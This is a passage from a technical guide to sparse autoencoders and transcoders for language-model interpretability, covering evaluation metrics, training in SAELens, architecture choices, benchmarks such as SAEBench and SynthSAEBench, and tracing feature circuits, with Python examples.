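In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether a good average score shows that a dictionary has found something the model learned. They trained dictionaries on models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights, which could not predict text. They labelled 100 features from each dictionary with EleutherAI's pipeline and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing.

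On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was clearer on the smallest model, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a gap in a one-layer model. In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell to about chance.

That control suggests why random models do so well. A random network still gives the same token a similar activation each time, and any particular word is rare in ordinary text. A sparse autoencoder can therefore learn a feature for one word, and a language model can label it easily. (Heap and colleagues also have toy experiments in which random networks seem to make their inputs sparser, but they leave open how much this contributes.)

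Another measure did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely its activity was spread over different tokens. The measure is zero if the feature is active on a single token and rises as its activity spreads over more tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if features there stand for more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the random models.

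This weakens average label scores as evidence that a dictionary has uncovered a model's computation. An individual label can still describe exactly when a feature is active, even if training had nothing to do with that feature. The "dashboard" feature's label is accurate, but a dictionary for a random model could easily contain a similar feature. Feature 6510 is better evidence of learning despite its wrong label, because nothing in a fully random model would make it treat "snake" and "silver" alike. A newcomer can make a similar check by entering different words with the same meaning, and then one word in several meanings. If the feature's activation depends only on the word, it may just be a word detector.

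Heap and colleagues conclude that common scores cannot establish that dictionaries for real models capture what those models have learned. They do not claim that the dictionaries fail to capture it. They recommend routine comparisons with random models and better measures of how abstract features are. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers considered the results valid but thought the labelling pipeline explained part of them. Their view is close to that of Heap and colleagues, since a pipeline that gives full marks for recognising single words is bad at detecting more abstract features.

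### Labels without example texts

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, label features from the weights alone. They check whether the ten tokens a feature promotes most are spelled alike and have similar vectors, and whether the feature's effect is concentrated on a few tokens. One feature that passes, from Gemma 2 9B, promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", tokens that are almost enough to identify it without a label.

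About a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B pass all three checks, but this figure depends heavily on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set them at the median of one layer in each model, so at most half of that layer's features could pass. The causal test is stronger evidence. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they set features that had passed to zero and compared the effect with that of removing a similar-sized feature that had failed the checks and was active on the same token. Removing the feature that had passed changed the logit of its top token more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model.

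A feature that fails may still do something useful, such as changing which tokens the next layer's attention heads attend to, which a list of promoted words would not show. How well the method works also depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8B has separate matrices for input and output, and hardly any of its early features promote a coherent set of tokens. For those features, Liu and Deng instead compare the encoder's weights with the input vectors to find the tokens that activate each feature. The promoted tokens of an early Llama feature are therefore likely to be less helpful than those of feature 6510.

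In May 2026, Lin and Chanin tried using natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English, to label features. They gave the autoencoder a feature's direction in place of an activation. For some features of Gemma 3 27B, the description matched the passages that activated the feature most strongly, and sometimes the existing label too. If the method proves reliable, it could be cheaper than using a frontier model, and it would not depend on the wording of a prompt or the choice of examples. But Lin and Chanin call their trial "super unscientific", and the descriptions can contain fabricated details.

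They also used the same models to score existing labels. Turning a label into an activation and comparing it with the feature's direction almost always gave a very bad score, probably because of a mistake in the approach. Comparing the label with the natural language autoencoder's own description worked somewhat better, especially when they used only the last paragraph. Using only the last paragraph helps because these particular models write three paragraphs and describe the token itself in the last one. A high score on this comparison means that two descriptions by language models agree, but both may be wrong about when the feature is active.

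## Training a dictionary of one's own

Most first projects do not need a new dictionary. A released one comes with labels and feature pages, and other people can check a finding by loading the same features. Training makes sense when no release covers the model, layer or kind of text under study. For example, Gemma Scope 2 has no dictionary with a medium L0 at layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, so anyone who wants one has to train it. Someone studying Finnish may also have to train their own. Sometimes training an existing dictionary a little further is enough, as when the volunteer atawfeek adapted base dictionaries to the chat version of Gemma 4 E4B.

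### The procedure in SAELens

Layer 7 of GPT-2 small makes a good exercise, because Bloom's dictionary for it does badly on passages longer than 128 tokens. This code, based on the SAELens training guide, trains a replacement of the same width on passages of 1,024 tokens:

```python
from sae_lens import (LanguageModelSAERunnerConfig, LanguageModelSAETrainingRunner,
                      BatchTopKTrainingSAEConfig, LoggingConfig)

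cfg = LanguageModelSAERunnerConfig(
    model_name="gpt2-small",
    hook_name="blocks.7.hook_resid_pre",
    model_from_pretrained_kwargs={"center_writing_weights": False},
    dataset_path="apollo-research/Skylion007-openwebtext-tokenizer-gpt2",
    is_dataset_tokenized=True,
    streaming=True,
    context_size=1024,
    training_tokens=300_000_000,
    train_batch_size_tokens=4096,
    lr_decay_steps=14_600,          # the last fifth of about 73,000 steps
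    sae=BatchTopKTrainingSAEConfig(d_in=768, d_sae=24_576, k=100),
    autocast=True, autocast_lm=True,
    n_checkpoints=5, checkpoint_path="checkpoints",
    logger=LoggingConfig(log_to_wandb=True, wandb_project="gpt2-layer-7"),
    device="cuda", seed=42,
)
sae = LanguageModelSAETrainingRunner(cfg).run()
sae.save_inference_model("gpt2-layer-7")
```

The training text should resemble whatever the project will study. This run uses OpenWebText, as Bloom's did, in a pre-tokenized version. With `streaming`, the text downloads during training, so the run starts at once and needs little disk space. A larger `context_size` gives a better dictionary but slows training.

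The program normally computes activations during training and then discards them. People who plan to train several dictionaries at the same point in the model can first store the activations with `CacheActivationsRunner`, so that the language model runs only once. For this run, storing 300 million activations of 768 numbers each, at 4 bytes per number, would take 0.92 terabytes of disk space.

The `sae` line sets the architecture, the width (`d_sae`) and the L0 (`k`). Beginners can also copy settings from another user's run, because every dictionary that SAELens users upload includes a configuration file. The `autocast` options speed up training considerably on most modern GPUs. Storing everything in the 16-bit format bfloat16 is riskier, because SAELens's developers find that dictionaries often train badly that way, and they do not know why.

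How many tokens to train on depends on the purpose of the run. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of dictionary at several points in a 500-million-token run, and many scores had made most of their gains by 50 million tokens. However, they warn that a small rise in a score can reflect a large improvement in the features, especially in wide dictionaries. A short run is therefore good for finding mistakes in the settings, and a longer one for training the dictionary the project will use.

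During training, the program sends charts of the L0, the squared error, the variance explained and the number of dead features to Weights & Biases, a website for tracking experiments. It also saves checkpoints so that an interrupted run can resume. Afterwards, the user should repeat the checks on L0, variance explained and prediction loss on new text, including passages of different lengths. Decode Research's *SAELens* documents `SAE.load_from_disk`, which reloads the finished dictionary. `upload_saes_to_huggingface` publishes it, and naming the folder after the hook point keeps other people from loading it at the wrong layer.

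The same program can train directly on Hugging Face language models that TransformerLens does not support. Decode Research's *Extending SAELens* covers vision models and other unusual cases, in which users supply the activations themselves.

### What a small run costs

Bloom needed 20 hours to train a dictionary of 50,000 features on 1 billion tokens. A week later, a dictionary of 25,000 features on 300 million tokens took 3 hours and had a similar L0, variance explained and prediction loss. Bloom credited three changes:

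- raising the learning rate gradually at the start
- starting the decoder's constant at a central point of the activations, their geometric median
- using ghost gradients, a way to revive features that have stopped responding

The smaller size of the second run can account for all the time saved. Work grows roughly with the number of features times the number of tokens, so the second run had 6.7 times less to do, and training time fell by the same factor, from 20 hours to 3. The three changes contributed at most by making a smaller run good enough.

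One of them, ghost gradients, did not work as intended. If a feature's input is negative on every token, ReLU always outputs zero, and small changes to the feature's encoder weights make no difference, so training cannot improve it. Ghost gradients are meant to solve this by replacing ReLU with an exponential for these "dead" features, because an exponential's output changes whenever its input does. Bloom's code applied ReLU first and then the exponential, so the output for a dead feature was always 1 and its encoder still received no gradient. After a reader found the bug, Bloom ran more tests and concluded that the later layers had few dead features simply because the dictionaries were narrower. A corrected version did reduce the number of dead features.

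In the discussion of his and his colleagues' benchmark, Adam Karvonen said that training six dictionaries for a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, on 200 million tokens costs about $1, including running the model to produce the activations. Each dictionary has 16,000 features and a different L0.

A rough calculation turns this into hours. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about 6. The part of Gemma 2 2B up to layer 12 has about 1 billion parameters, and each dictionary has 75 million:

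activations: 2 × 1 billion × 200 million = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations

six dictionaries: 6 × 6 × 75 million × 200 million ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations

An A100, a data-centre GPU rated at 312 trillion operations per second, would need a little over an hour and a half at half that speed. Renting one for that long costs a few dollars at most, so Karvonen's figure is plausible for an efficient run. It also fits the SAELens guide, according to which a decent dictionary for a real language model takes a matter of hours on one A100. (A complete suite such as Gemma Scope is far beyond this budget.)

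### Choosing an architecture

SAELens offers several architectures, most of which try to repair a fault in an earlier one.

| Architecture | What it improves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU with an L1 penalty) | Easy to train and understand; more stable across random seeds than TopK | Shrinks feature activations; worst reconstruction |
| Gated | Less shrinkage | Newer designs have replaced it |
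| TopK | Sets L0 directly and needs no penalty | Uses the same number of features on simple and complex tokens |
| BatchTopK | Lets the number of features vary between tokens | One threshold for all features after training |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each feature | Harder to tune; DeepMind's version works best with 2 billion tokens or more |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | Less feature absorption | Slower; slightly worse reconstruction; more settings to choose |
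| Matching pursuit | Often explains more variance at the same L0 | Easily 10 to 100 times slower; worse features in tests with known answers |

BatchTopK is TopK with the limit applied across the whole batch instead of to each token. Suppose a batch has two tokens and K is 2. The strongest features score 9, 8 and 7 on one token, and 3, 1 and 0 on the other. TopK keeps two per token, so it drops the 7 and keeps the 1. BatchTopK keeps the four highest scores in the batch, which are 9, 8, 7 and 3. Since the result for one token should not depend on the rest of the batch, SAELens saves the finished dictionary as a JumpReLU one with a fixed threshold.

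Matching pursuit chooses features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. For the activation (3, 4) in the earlier example, it picks R first, because the activation extends furthest along R, and subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Nothing is left, so it stops. The method is slow because each choice depends on the one before.

BatchTopK is the easiest modern choice for a first dictionary. Matryoshka training is worth the extra trouble if the project depends on general concepts, such as "animal", that more specific features might absorb. SAELens's developers advise against making the inner levels very narrow, because a narrow dictionary tends to mix concepts that occur together.

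### Features that never fire or always fire

Dead features waste part of the dictionary. In Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries, 20% of the features at layer 0 were dead, but none were from layer 6 onwards. Counting dead features accurately takes a lot of text. At layer 1, Bloom found 17% dead, while the researcher who repeated the tests found 54% on the same dataset. Bloom pointed out that the researcher's sample of 8,192 tokens was far too small. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 has a 44% chance of not activating anywhere in such a sample.

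Modern training methods add an auxiliary loss that trains dead features. With a standard dictionary, raising the L1 penalty slowly at the start of training also helps keep features from dying. If many still die, the dictionary may be too wide for the training text.

The opposite problem is features that are active on a large share of tokens, which are easy to miss when looking only at the average L0. An L0 of 50 could come from thousands of rare features or from 40 that are always on plus a few others. A histogram of how often each feature is active distinguishes the two cases. Bloom found this distribution one of the most important things to get right when choosing settings.

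With an L1 penalty, the same λ can also have different effects at different layers. If activations are twice as long, the squared error becomes four times as large but the penalty only doubles, so the penalty is half as strong relative to the error. Activations in GPT-2 get longer in later layers, and Bloom used the same λ for every layer. The L0 rose from 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9. SAELens can rescale activations to a standard average length during training, which makes settings easier to reuse across layers.

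### An L0 that mixes concepts

A wrong L0 is harder to notice because the charts can look fine. Suppose a model represents two concepts along the directions P = (1, 0) and Q = (0, 1), and has three equally common activations: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A dictionary with features P and Q reconstructs all three perfectly if it can use both features on (1, 1). If it can use only one feature per token, it misses one of the two concepts in (1, 1), for a total squared error of 1.

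Training can reduce this error by tilting P towards Q. If P becomes (0.8, 0.6), the error is 0.36 on (1, 0), zero on (0, 1) and 0.04 on (1, 1), for a total of 0.40. The dictionary now represents the first concept incorrectly but reconstructs the inputs better.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same effect in a toy model with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average. A dictionary trained with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 correctly. At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than one built from the correct directions (4.88), so comparing the two by reconstruction would have favored the incorrect dictionary.

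When the L0 is too low, features throughout the dictionary mix concepts. Features for concepts that tend to occur together each contain a bit of the other. If the concepts tend to exclude each other, the amount is negative, so a feature for French poetry might contain a little "not Harry Potter". In the toy model, an L0 that was too high also mixed concepts but left many features correct, whereas one that was too low affected every feature. Lowering the L0 from 20 to 11 during training still produced the right features, but raising it from 2 to 11 did not, because training had already settled on mixtures that it could not fully undo.

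In a real model nobody knows the right L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for a side effect of mixing. Features that share pieces of the same concepts point in more similar directions, and this average over all pairs of features rises:

c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

In the two-concept example, c is 0 for the correct dictionary and 0.6 for the tilted one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many L0 values. In both models, c jumped once the L0 fell much below 200, and the features detected labelled concepts best at an L0 of around 200. They conclude that most released dictionaries are too sparse, since many have an L0 below 100.

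McDougall and colleagues instead advise a medium L0 of 30 to 60, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise between their tests. The disagreement is partly about aims, since a low L0 gives a person fewer features to read. The evidence for 200 comes from small models, and for Gemma's layer 5, c stays almost flat over a wide range of L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trust the measure more for ruling out an L0 that is too low than for finding the best one. A beginner could do short training runs at an L0 of 50, 100 and 200 and check whether the features that matter to the project appear in all three.

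### Different features from different seeds

The `seed` in the code sets the random numbers from which training starts. If a dictionary finds the model's own list of concepts, the seed should hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK dictionaries that differed only in the seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other dictionary. The paired dictionaries shared 42% of their 32,768 features for an MLP in Pythia 160M, but only 30% of their 131,000 features for one in Llama 3 8B.

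Even across nine dictionaries trained on the Pythia MLP with different seeds, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Wider dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their features, while longer training and the older L1 penalty increased the proportion shared. Many of the unshared features had good labels, so a label that fits well does not show that another run would find the same feature.

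Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more reassuring account. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features for layer 7 of GPT-2 small and checked how often each feature reappeared, comparing only decoder directions. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Most features either came back nearly every time or almost never did. (The higher figure than Paulo and Belrose's may reflect the smaller dictionary, the different model and the looser test.)

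Removing the unstable features did much less harm to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing the stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their being active less often. The unstable features also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic labels, compared with 11% for the stable features.

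Taken together, though, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. Training may find the right region each time but divide it into features differently. An unstable feature can therefore reflect something real in the model even if it isn't one of the model's natural units.

A project that depends on one feature should look for that feature in a second dictionary trained with another seed. This code finds the features in `sae_a` that have a close match in `sae_b`:

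```python
from torch.nn.functional import normalize

overlap = normalize(sae_a.W_dec, dim=1) @ normalize(sae_b.W_dec, dim=1).T
reappears = overlap.max(dim=1).values >= 0.7
```

Users of Gemma Scope cannot run this check with the released files alone. DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every dictionary in the suite from the same seed.

### SAEBench and the trouble with reconstruction

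Researchers long judged new architectures mainly by how well they reconstructed activations at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to test other qualities as well. It has eight tests:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text with the reconstruction in place |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can tell from a feature's label where it is active |
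| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features can detect a concept, such as the language of a text |
| Absorption | How often a first-letter feature misses words because other features have taken over its work |
| RAVEL | Whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan but still expect Parisians to speak French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes hazardous biology knowledge and leaves other knowledge intact |
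| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few features stops a biased classifier from using gender to guess a profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the features for one category harms the detection of that category alone |

For SAEBench, researchers trained more than 200 dictionaries with seven architectures and three widths, and mostly compared those for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At the usual L0 values, Matryoshka dictionaries did best on five of the eight tests (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP). But they reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries. Standard dictionaries had the worst reconstruction and did worse than the other architectures on most tests, though wide ones with an L0 above 200 were the best at detecting a concept with a single feature.

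Increasing dictionary width from 4,000 to 65,000 features generally improved reconstruction and label scores, but worsened absorption and SCR for most architectures. Matryoshka dictionaries got only slightly worse on absorption and generally improved on SCR.

Reconstruction is a poor guide because a dictionary can improve it in ways that make its features less useful. An unlimited dictionary, for example, could have a separate feature for every activation, which would give perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1 but explain nothing. Real dictionaries improve reconstruction in less extreme ways, such as absorption and the mixing of concepts. Matryoshka training prevents some of this, which helps explain why its reconstruction is worse.

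The tests also have faults. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from the suite, which he had helped to build, and recommends against using SCR or TPP. When 500 features were removed at a time, dictionaries scored worse on both tests the longer they trained. Chanin also constructed a perfect dictionary for artificial data, and SCR ranked it below 11 of 35 trained ones. Two of the five wins for Matryoshka dictionaries are therefore weak evidence. The other three still favour them, and Chanin did not audit the absorption test, which measures one specific fault in a dictionary.

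The remaining tests can distinguish very different dictionaries but often not similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka dictionary with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed. The best test of usefulness was a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. Repeating it on the same dictionary changed the score so little that a difference of 0.008 between two dictionaries is probably not just noise in the test, though it could still come from the training seed.

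A recent proposal shows why this matters when choosing a training method. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with an ellipsis to break up words that usually occur together. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised the absorption score (higher is better here) from 90.8 to 94.6 at an L0 of 20, but lowered it from 99.0 to 97.3 at an L0 of 80. Some of the other reported gains are on SCR and TPP, so the main evidence for the method is the reduced absorption at low L0, where absorption is worst.

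Beginners can compare the original dictionaries on Neuronpedia, where Karvonen and colleagues also link to code for testing new ones. A full evaluation takes one to two hours per dictionary.

### Synthetic data with known answers

All these tests are indirect because nobody has a list of the concepts inside a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoid this problem by generating artificial activations from their own list of 16,384 concepts, each assigned a direction in a 768-dimensional space. For each sample, a program chooses which concepts are present, gives each a strength and adds up the weighted directions. The dictionary gets only the sum, as it would with a real model.

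The program imitates some difficulties of real text. A few concepts are common, most are rare, and some tend to occur together. About two thirds belong to family trees, in which "dog" can be present only if "animal" is, and "dog" and "bird" cannot both be present under the same "animal". The standard test trains a dictionary of 4,096 features, deliberately too few to cover every concept, on 200 million samples. This takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100, a faster GPU than the A100, so a beginner could compare five architectures in an afternoon.

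Researchers can then directly measure how closely each feature's direction matches a real concept and how accurately the feature detects it. Matryoshka dictionaries did best on both measures despite poor reconstruction. This supports the SAEBench result without relying on SCR or TPP. But their average F1 score for detection peaked at about 0.88, while classifiers trained on the correct labels reached 0.97.

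Matching pursuit did the reverse, reconstructing best but finding poor features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the concepts into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, matching pursuit explained more of the variance while its features got worse, because it had learned to use accidental overlaps between directions. Nobody could have shown this in a language model, because researchers have no list of its correct directions to compare with and cannot adjust the overlap.

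Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* describes its benchmark as a complement to tests on real models. If a method cannot recover concepts that really are simple directions, there is little reason to expect it to work on a language model. Success is much weaker evidence, because real models may represent some concepts in other ways, and nobody knows how many concepts they have or how much the directions overlap.

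Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the bottleneck is the dictionaries and their training, not the assumption that concepts are directions. Their results show that the dictionaries have faults even when the assumption holds. But the results cannot show that the assumption holds in language models, where both it and the dictionaries could be causing the problems.

Which method performs best can also depend on how researchers generate the data. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, trained dictionaries on artificial signals before and after stretching some directions up to 100 times more than others. Training on the unstretched version recovered the concepts better when they were created before the stretching (a score of 0.84 against 0.50), while training on the stretched version did better when they were created in the stretched space (0.84 against 0.48).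 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied several of their own assumptions, and Matryoshka dictionaries generally kept their lead. But when the strength of each concept varied more from sample to sample, the old standard architecture matched the true directions best.

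## Tracing a circuit made of dictionary features

Even a well-trained dictionary covers only one place in a model. To explain how the model arrives at an output, researchers still have to work out which features matter and how they affect one another, much as Wang and colleagues did with attention heads. Dictionaries let researchers build circuits from features and find the important ones without a hypothesis. Researchers must still test a circuit by changing the model, and for behaviours that depend on where heads attend, circuits made of features can explain less than circuits made of attention heads.

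### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues traced how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. They trained dictionaries for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer. A dictionary's reconstruction and its error add up exactly to the original activation, so they could treat the features and errors as parts of the model itself. Each node in their circuits is either a single feature or a whole error vector.

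The model should continue "The teacher" with "is" and "The teachers" with "are", so a suitable measure, m, is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". Patching a feature's value from the second prompt into the first would show how much it matters, but this takes a separate run for every feature. The slope of m with respect to each feature gives a quick estimate for all of them, from two runs forward through the model and one backward:

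change in m ≈ slope × (new value − old value)

The estimate fails where the slope changes. Suppose m stays at zero until a feature reaches 2, then rises by 1 for every unit. If the feature goes from 1 to 5, m rises by 3, but the estimate is zero because the slope at 1 is zero. Averaging the slope over ten points between the two values gives 0.8, so the estimate becomes 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. Marks and colleagues found that the estimate from a single slope was accurate for most features but too low in the earliest layers, so they used the average.

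They then checked the circuits by ablation. They replaced every node outside a circuit with its average value and computed

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(model) − m(nothing)]

where m(nothing) is the measure when every node has its average value. A circuit that does as well as the full model scores 1. (They left the first two layers intact, because features there often respond to particular words that may not recur in the test prompts.) Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Part of that advantage comes from the error nodes, each of which is a whole vector that nobody can interpret. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged the model's performance.

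A circuit small enough to read explains less of the model's behaviour than a larger one. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues drew a circuit of 86 nodes that gives a plausible account, but its faithfulness is 0.21, meaning it covers only about a fifth of the behaviour. Some of its features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and others promote matching verbs. A second route uses features that detect where the middle clause begins and ends to carry the subject's number past that clause.

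Feature circuits can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions on data in which gender always predicted the profession. A person then read the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those unrelated to profession. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%.

### Why transcoders suit this task

MLPs are the main obstacle to tracing connections between sparse autoencoder features. A feature before an MLP affects a feature after it through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a gradient measured on one input may not hold on another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda avoided this problem in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) by replacing the MLP with a transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads the MLP's input through its encoder weights and adds its direction to the output, so no neurons remain between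 one feature and the next.

The two remaining nonlinear steps are the attention weights and the normalisation that rescales the residual stream before each layer. Researchers record both during an ordinary run on the prompt and hold them fixed. Only addition and multiplication by constants then lie between two transcoder features, so the direct effect of one on the other is linear.

For example, suppose a Dallas feature has an activation of 3 and the direction (2, 1), and a later Texas feature on the same token has encoder weights (0.5, 1). The direct effect through the residual stream is

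3 × (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) = 6

If one earlier feature contributes 6, another contributes −2 and a reconstruction error contributes 1, the Texas feature's total input is 5, so it activates if its threshold is below 5. When an earlier feature and the Texas feature are on different tokens, attention heads carry the effect between them, scaled by the heads' fixed weights. One backward pass from the Texas feature gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on it.

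Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, call the resulting diagram an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the likely next tokens, and its edges are the direct effects between them. Switching to transcoders need not make the dictionary worse. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders in six places in an image generator, and at the same L0 the transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs equally well or slightly better.

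### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

A per-layer transcoder stands in for one MLP. A feature of a cross-layer transcoder also reads from one layer, but it can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction of the output at layer ℓ therefore adds up contributions from all the layers so far:

ŷ_ℓ = W₁→ℓ a₁ + W₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Wℓ→ℓ aℓ

Here aₖ holds the activations of the features that read from layer k, and Wₖ→ℓ holds the directions they write at layer ℓ.

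Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths through a graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues' per-layer graph had a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph had Copenhagen features only in layer 1. For a prompt of this kind, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one.

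The model may not take the shorter path shown in the cross-layer graph. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other through later layers. The cross-layer graph omits these steps. The sparsity penalty favours such shortcuts because one feature that writes to many layers can incur a smaller penalty than a chain of features.

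In *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), researchers from five organisations, including Lindsey and Ameisen, compared many designs on GPT-2 small. Cross-layer transcoders generally captured more of the computation, even with the same number of parameters. Per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse, and they are easier to train because each layer's transcoder can be trained in a separate run.

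### The Dallas graph, step by step

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open library for generating and testing these graphs. Neuronpedia also runs the library on its website. In one public example, Gemma 2 2B has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The example uses Gemma Scope's per-layer transcoders, each with 16,384 features, according to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*.

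To trace a circuit, the user chooses a target and a prompt that stops just before the token to explain, which here is "Austin". By default, Decode Research's *circuit-tracer* library traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer tokens cover 95% of the probability. Since February 2026, according to the library's release notes, users have also been able to choose their own tokens or the difference between two logits. This lets them use the same kind of measure as Wang and colleagues, who subtracted Mary's logit from John's.

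**Generate the graph.** On Neuronpedia, this takes a click on "New Graph" and a few seconds. In Python, it takes a few lines and a GPU with about 15 GB of memory, such as the free ones on Google Colab:

```python
from circuit_tracer import ReplacementModel, attribute
from circuit_tracer.utils import create_graph_files
from circuit_tracer.frontend.local_server import serve

model = ReplacementModel.from_pretrained("google/gemma-2-2b", "gemma")
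prompt = "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is"

graph = attribute(model, prompt)
create_graph_files(graph_or_path=graph, slug="dallas", output_path="graph_files",
                   node_threshold=0.8, edge_threshold=0.98)
server = serve(data_dir="graph_files")      # view the graph in a browser
```

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the library prunes it. It ranks nodes by their influence on the output through all paths. To calculate this, it ignores the signs of the edges, scales each node's inputs so that they add up to 1, and multiplies along each path. Suppose 70% of the input to "Austin" comes from a Texas feature, 80% of that feature's input comes from the token "Dallas", and error nodes supply the rest. The influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

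The same numbers give two measures of how much a graph explains. The replacement score is the share of influence that goes all the way back to the prompt's tokens, here 0.56. The completeness score gives partial credit. It is the average share of a node's input that does not come from errors, with more weight on influential nodes:

(1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.74

For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for a cross-layer graph, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for a per-layer graph. The per-layer features explained single steps about as well, but their paths were longer, so errors could enter at more points.

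Pruning lowers the scores, because whatever it removes counts as error. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for an acronym prompt at four thresholds:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

**Group the features.** Several features often do the same job on a prompt, so users combine them into "supernodes" and name them. Hanna and colleagues link to a saved version of the Dallas graph with these groups:

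| Group | Token | Features, as layer:number |
|---|---|---|
| capital | "capital" | 1:1000, 3:13984, 4:7671, 6:4662, 15:4494 |
| state | "state" | 0:13727, 6:4012 |
| Texas | "Dallas" | 4:13154, 7:6861, 14:2268, 16:25, 19:7477, 20:15589 |
| preposition followed by place name | "is" | 18:6101, 19:1445 |
| capital cities / say a capital city | "is" | 7:691, 16:4298, 17:7178, 21:5943 |

Automatic labels help with this step but can mislead. An older label for feature 21:5943 mixed locations, political words and code (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). A newer method that looks at the tokens the feature promotes gave the label "cities".

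The groups suggest that the model gets from Dallas to Texas, then combines Texas with "capital" to get Austin. In the graph for a similar prompt, Lindsey and colleagues also found direct paths from Dallas to Austin. The model may therefore look up the state and recall the answer directly at the same time.

**Intervene.** The graph is only a hypothesis until someone changes the features in the model. This code sets the Texas group to zero on the token "Dallas", which is number 9 when counting from the start-of-text token at 0:

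```python
texas = [(4, 13154), (7, 6861), (14, 2268), (16, 25), (19, 7477), (20, 15589)]
off = [(layer, 9, feature, 0.0) for layer, feature in texas]
new_logits, _ = model.feature_intervention(prompt, off)
```

The "Steer" button on Neuronpedia does the same thing. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, used it to push the Texas group below zero, and the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York. When Lin pushed down the "capital" group instead, the model answered "Texas". In each case the model lost one step and kept the other, as the hypothesis predicts.

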